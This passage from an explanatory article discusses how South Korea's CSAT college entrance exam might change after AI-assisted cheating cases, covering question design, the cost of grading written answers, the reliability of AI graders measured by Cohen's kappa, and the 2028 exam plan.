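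An exam question is also supposed to provide information about the student, and a machine's score doesn't change that information. If applicants answer without help, an engineering department learns as much from a calculus question about whether they can integrate as it did before Claude's perfect score. To show that the questions have become worse at selecting students, reformers would need other evidence, such as a weaker link between CSAT scores and later results at university.

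The stronger case for reform is about how students spend their time. Many of the graduates who retake the exam spend another year mainly getting faster and more accurate at familiar kinds of questions. If software can do that work in minutes, the extra year may still get them a university place, but what they learn is less useful afterwards. Because everyone competes for the same places, no student can safely stop practising unless the exam changes.

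Some of that practice remains useful with AI. The Korea Times' *AI cheating is forcing Korea to rethink CSAT* (2026) argues that students need their own knowledge to judge AI-generated answers. For the same reason, it recommends that exams give more weight to explaining solutions, finding errors and applying knowledge to unfamiliar problems.

Not all of this requires written answers. A question could show a solution to √(*x* + 3) = *x* − 3 that squares both sides, rearranges to get *x*² − 7*x* + 6 = 0, factors this into (*x* − 1)(*x* − 6) = 0, and concludes that *x* is 1 or 6. The student has to choose the first line that doesn't follow. That line is the conclusion, because *x* = 1 makes the left side of the original equation 2 and the right side −2. A machine could mark this as easily as any other multiple-choice question.

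An AI model would find that error at once, so the question doesn't protect against cheating, but it does test a skill that people need when they use AI. Much of the argument after the 2027 exam confuses whether a question is secure with whether it tests something worth learning.

Kwon Jun-su, a psychiatrist at Hanyang University, suggests in a column for 세계일보 that South Korea consider testing students' abilities with and without AI separately, as the University of Sydney does. Sydney tests core skills under supervision, without AI, and uses open assignments to see how well students work with it. Kwon concedes that oral and face-to-face tests would be hard to give to hundreds of thousands of CSAT candidates.

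### Who wants what

Jung Geun-sik, Seoul's education superintendent, had proposed abolishing the CSAT by 2040. After the cheating cases, Jung wondered whether the exam would still be viable "next year or the year after", according to The Korea Times' *AI could shorten CSAT's lifespan*. The remark is best read as alarm, because a superintendent can't abolish the exam, and universities would need another way to fill the places they award mainly on CSAT scores.

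Sung Ki-sun, another former head of KICE, favours written answers and points to China's college entrance exam, where they take up about three quarters of the answer sheet. So even a very large national exam can include written answers, but South Korean families might not accept the grading.

Many people value the CSAT because it leaves little to a grader's judgment. In Times Higher Education's *South Korea vows to prosecute students using AI glasses in exams*, David Tizzard, who teaches Korean studies in Seoul, says Koreans believe their system is at least "gruelling for everyone equally". An education professor writing in OhmyNews argues that objective grading doesn't make an exam valid, since it can lead examiners to test whatever is easy to measure. But the professor also warns that a test of inquiry and reasoning would create new inequality if only some students had lessons that prepared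 them.

Overall support for written questions fell during public deliberation in the summer, although support among high school students rose by 50 percentage points, according to 박 (2026), in *수능 서·논술형 도입, 고교생 찬성 50%P ‘폭증’…학부모·교원은 신중론*. Participants considered fair grading the most important problem to solve. The deliberation took place before the tax exam confession, which may have changed some minds.

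If 490,000 candidates each wrote five answers and two people each spent two minutes on every answer, grading would take roughly 163,000 hours, or about 20 working days for a thousand graders working eight hours a day. KICE currently takes about three weeks from the exam to the score reports, so the time looks manageable, but only with a thousand qualified people who apply the same standard.

Another proposal would turn the CSAT into a qualifying exam and let universities select students themselves. KAIST already relies heavily on interviews, in which candidates work on problems for an hour and then discuss their answers for 30 minutes. OhmyNews reports that KAIST fills 470 of its 880 regular places for 2027 by interview and only 15 mainly on CSAT scores, and that it will drop the CSAT route for 2028.

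Giving such interviews to everyone who takes the CSAT, with two interviewers each, would take about 62,000 working days in total. The regular proctors already work more than that, about 75,000 days at one day each, but interviewers would also need to be able to judge a mathematical argument. The interviews would be spread over many days, so the examiners would need fresh questions because early candidates could pass theirs on to later ones.

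### Can AI grade written answers?

Some officials hope AI can make the grading of written answers more consistent. Chaeum AI, a platform for schools, proposes a score for each answer with an explanation, and a teacher accepts or changes the score. According to The Korea Times, 66 schools used it in 2025 and more than 130 are testing it in 2026.

The evidence for its reliability is encouraging but thin. Lee Kyu-min, a Yonsei University professor who helped develop the platform, said studies in both years found that the AI agreed with human graders about as often as trained human graders agreed with each other. The newspaper gives no figures.

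Those figures would matter, because some agreement is just chance. Suppose 80 percent of answers to a question get the mark and 20 percent don't. Two graders who awarded marks at random in those proportions would agree 0.8² + 0.2² = 68 percent of the time. If they actually agreed on 84 percent of answers, that would be only half of the possible improvement over chance. Researchers often report this as Cohen's kappa:

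kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5

Graders with the same agreement rate can also make different kinds of error. If a grader is off by one point on each of ten answers, sometimes too high and sometimes too low, the errors partly cancel and the total is typically off by about three points. A system that always deducts a point for an unusual but valid method would be off by one point just as often, but a student who used such methods on all ten answers would lose ten points. If one AI system graded the whole national exam, every student who used those methods would lose the same points.

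A useful study would report how much the AI and human graders agree beyond chance, and check whether the AI consistently marks some groups of students too low. The human graders should work without seeing the AI's proposed score, since they might otherwise go along with it.

Teachers in the trial don't expect the software to replace them. Park So-young, a science teacher, regards it as an extra pair of eyes and says teachers still need time to review answers and discuss difficult ones. Jung Eun-jung, who teaches high school, found it hardest to agree with colleagues on what counts as a "valid" explanation. AI can apply a definition consistently, but someone still has to write one that students and parents accept. Someone must also be clearly responsible if the system gets a student's score wrong, and responsibility is one of the disputes 박 describes.

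### The 2028 exam and the decisions still to come

The next CSAT, in November 2027, will follow a plan that the education ministry completed in 2023 and that is unrelated to the cheating cases. All candidates will take the same papers in Korean and math, without electives, and everyone who takes the inquiry section will be tested on both integrated social studies and integrated science. HeadTopics' *2027학년도 수능 D-1, AI 부정행위 예방 및 시험 규칙 대폭 강화* notes that candidates in 2026 could still choose up to two of 17 science and social studies subjects. Math will no longer include geometry or the more advanced part of calculus. The plan doesn't introduce essay questions.

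This makes the math result easier for AI testers to interpret, because a model and a student will answer the same 30 questions. But a perfect score will be slightly weaker evidence of a model's accuracy. By the calculation used for Claude's test, full marks on 30 questions would give a lower bound of 90 percent for accuracy, compared with 94 percent for full marks on 46 questions.

Larger changes depend on the National Education Commission, a presidential body that plans long-term policy. According to iNews24, it proposed in August that the CSAT use fixed grade thresholds in every subject and include written questions, with a final decision due around March 2027. Fixed thresholds would make each paper's difficulty matter even more, as the 2026 English paper showed.

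The commission postponed the draft of its ten-year plan from October to the end of the year because its members disagreed, partly over written questions, 이데일리 reports. On 20 November, President Lee called for a rapid overhaul of national exams. The commission's chair, Cha Jeong-in, replied that it cannot settle the issue of written questions in the CSAT in one or two years and is considering expanding them in school exams first, according to SBS.

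Cha's order makes sense because a grading mistake in a school test affects one class and a teacher can correct it the next day, while thousands of students could lose a university place over the same mistake in the CSAT. By early December, the government had moved quickly on punishment and detection but not decided on any new kind of question for the CSAT.
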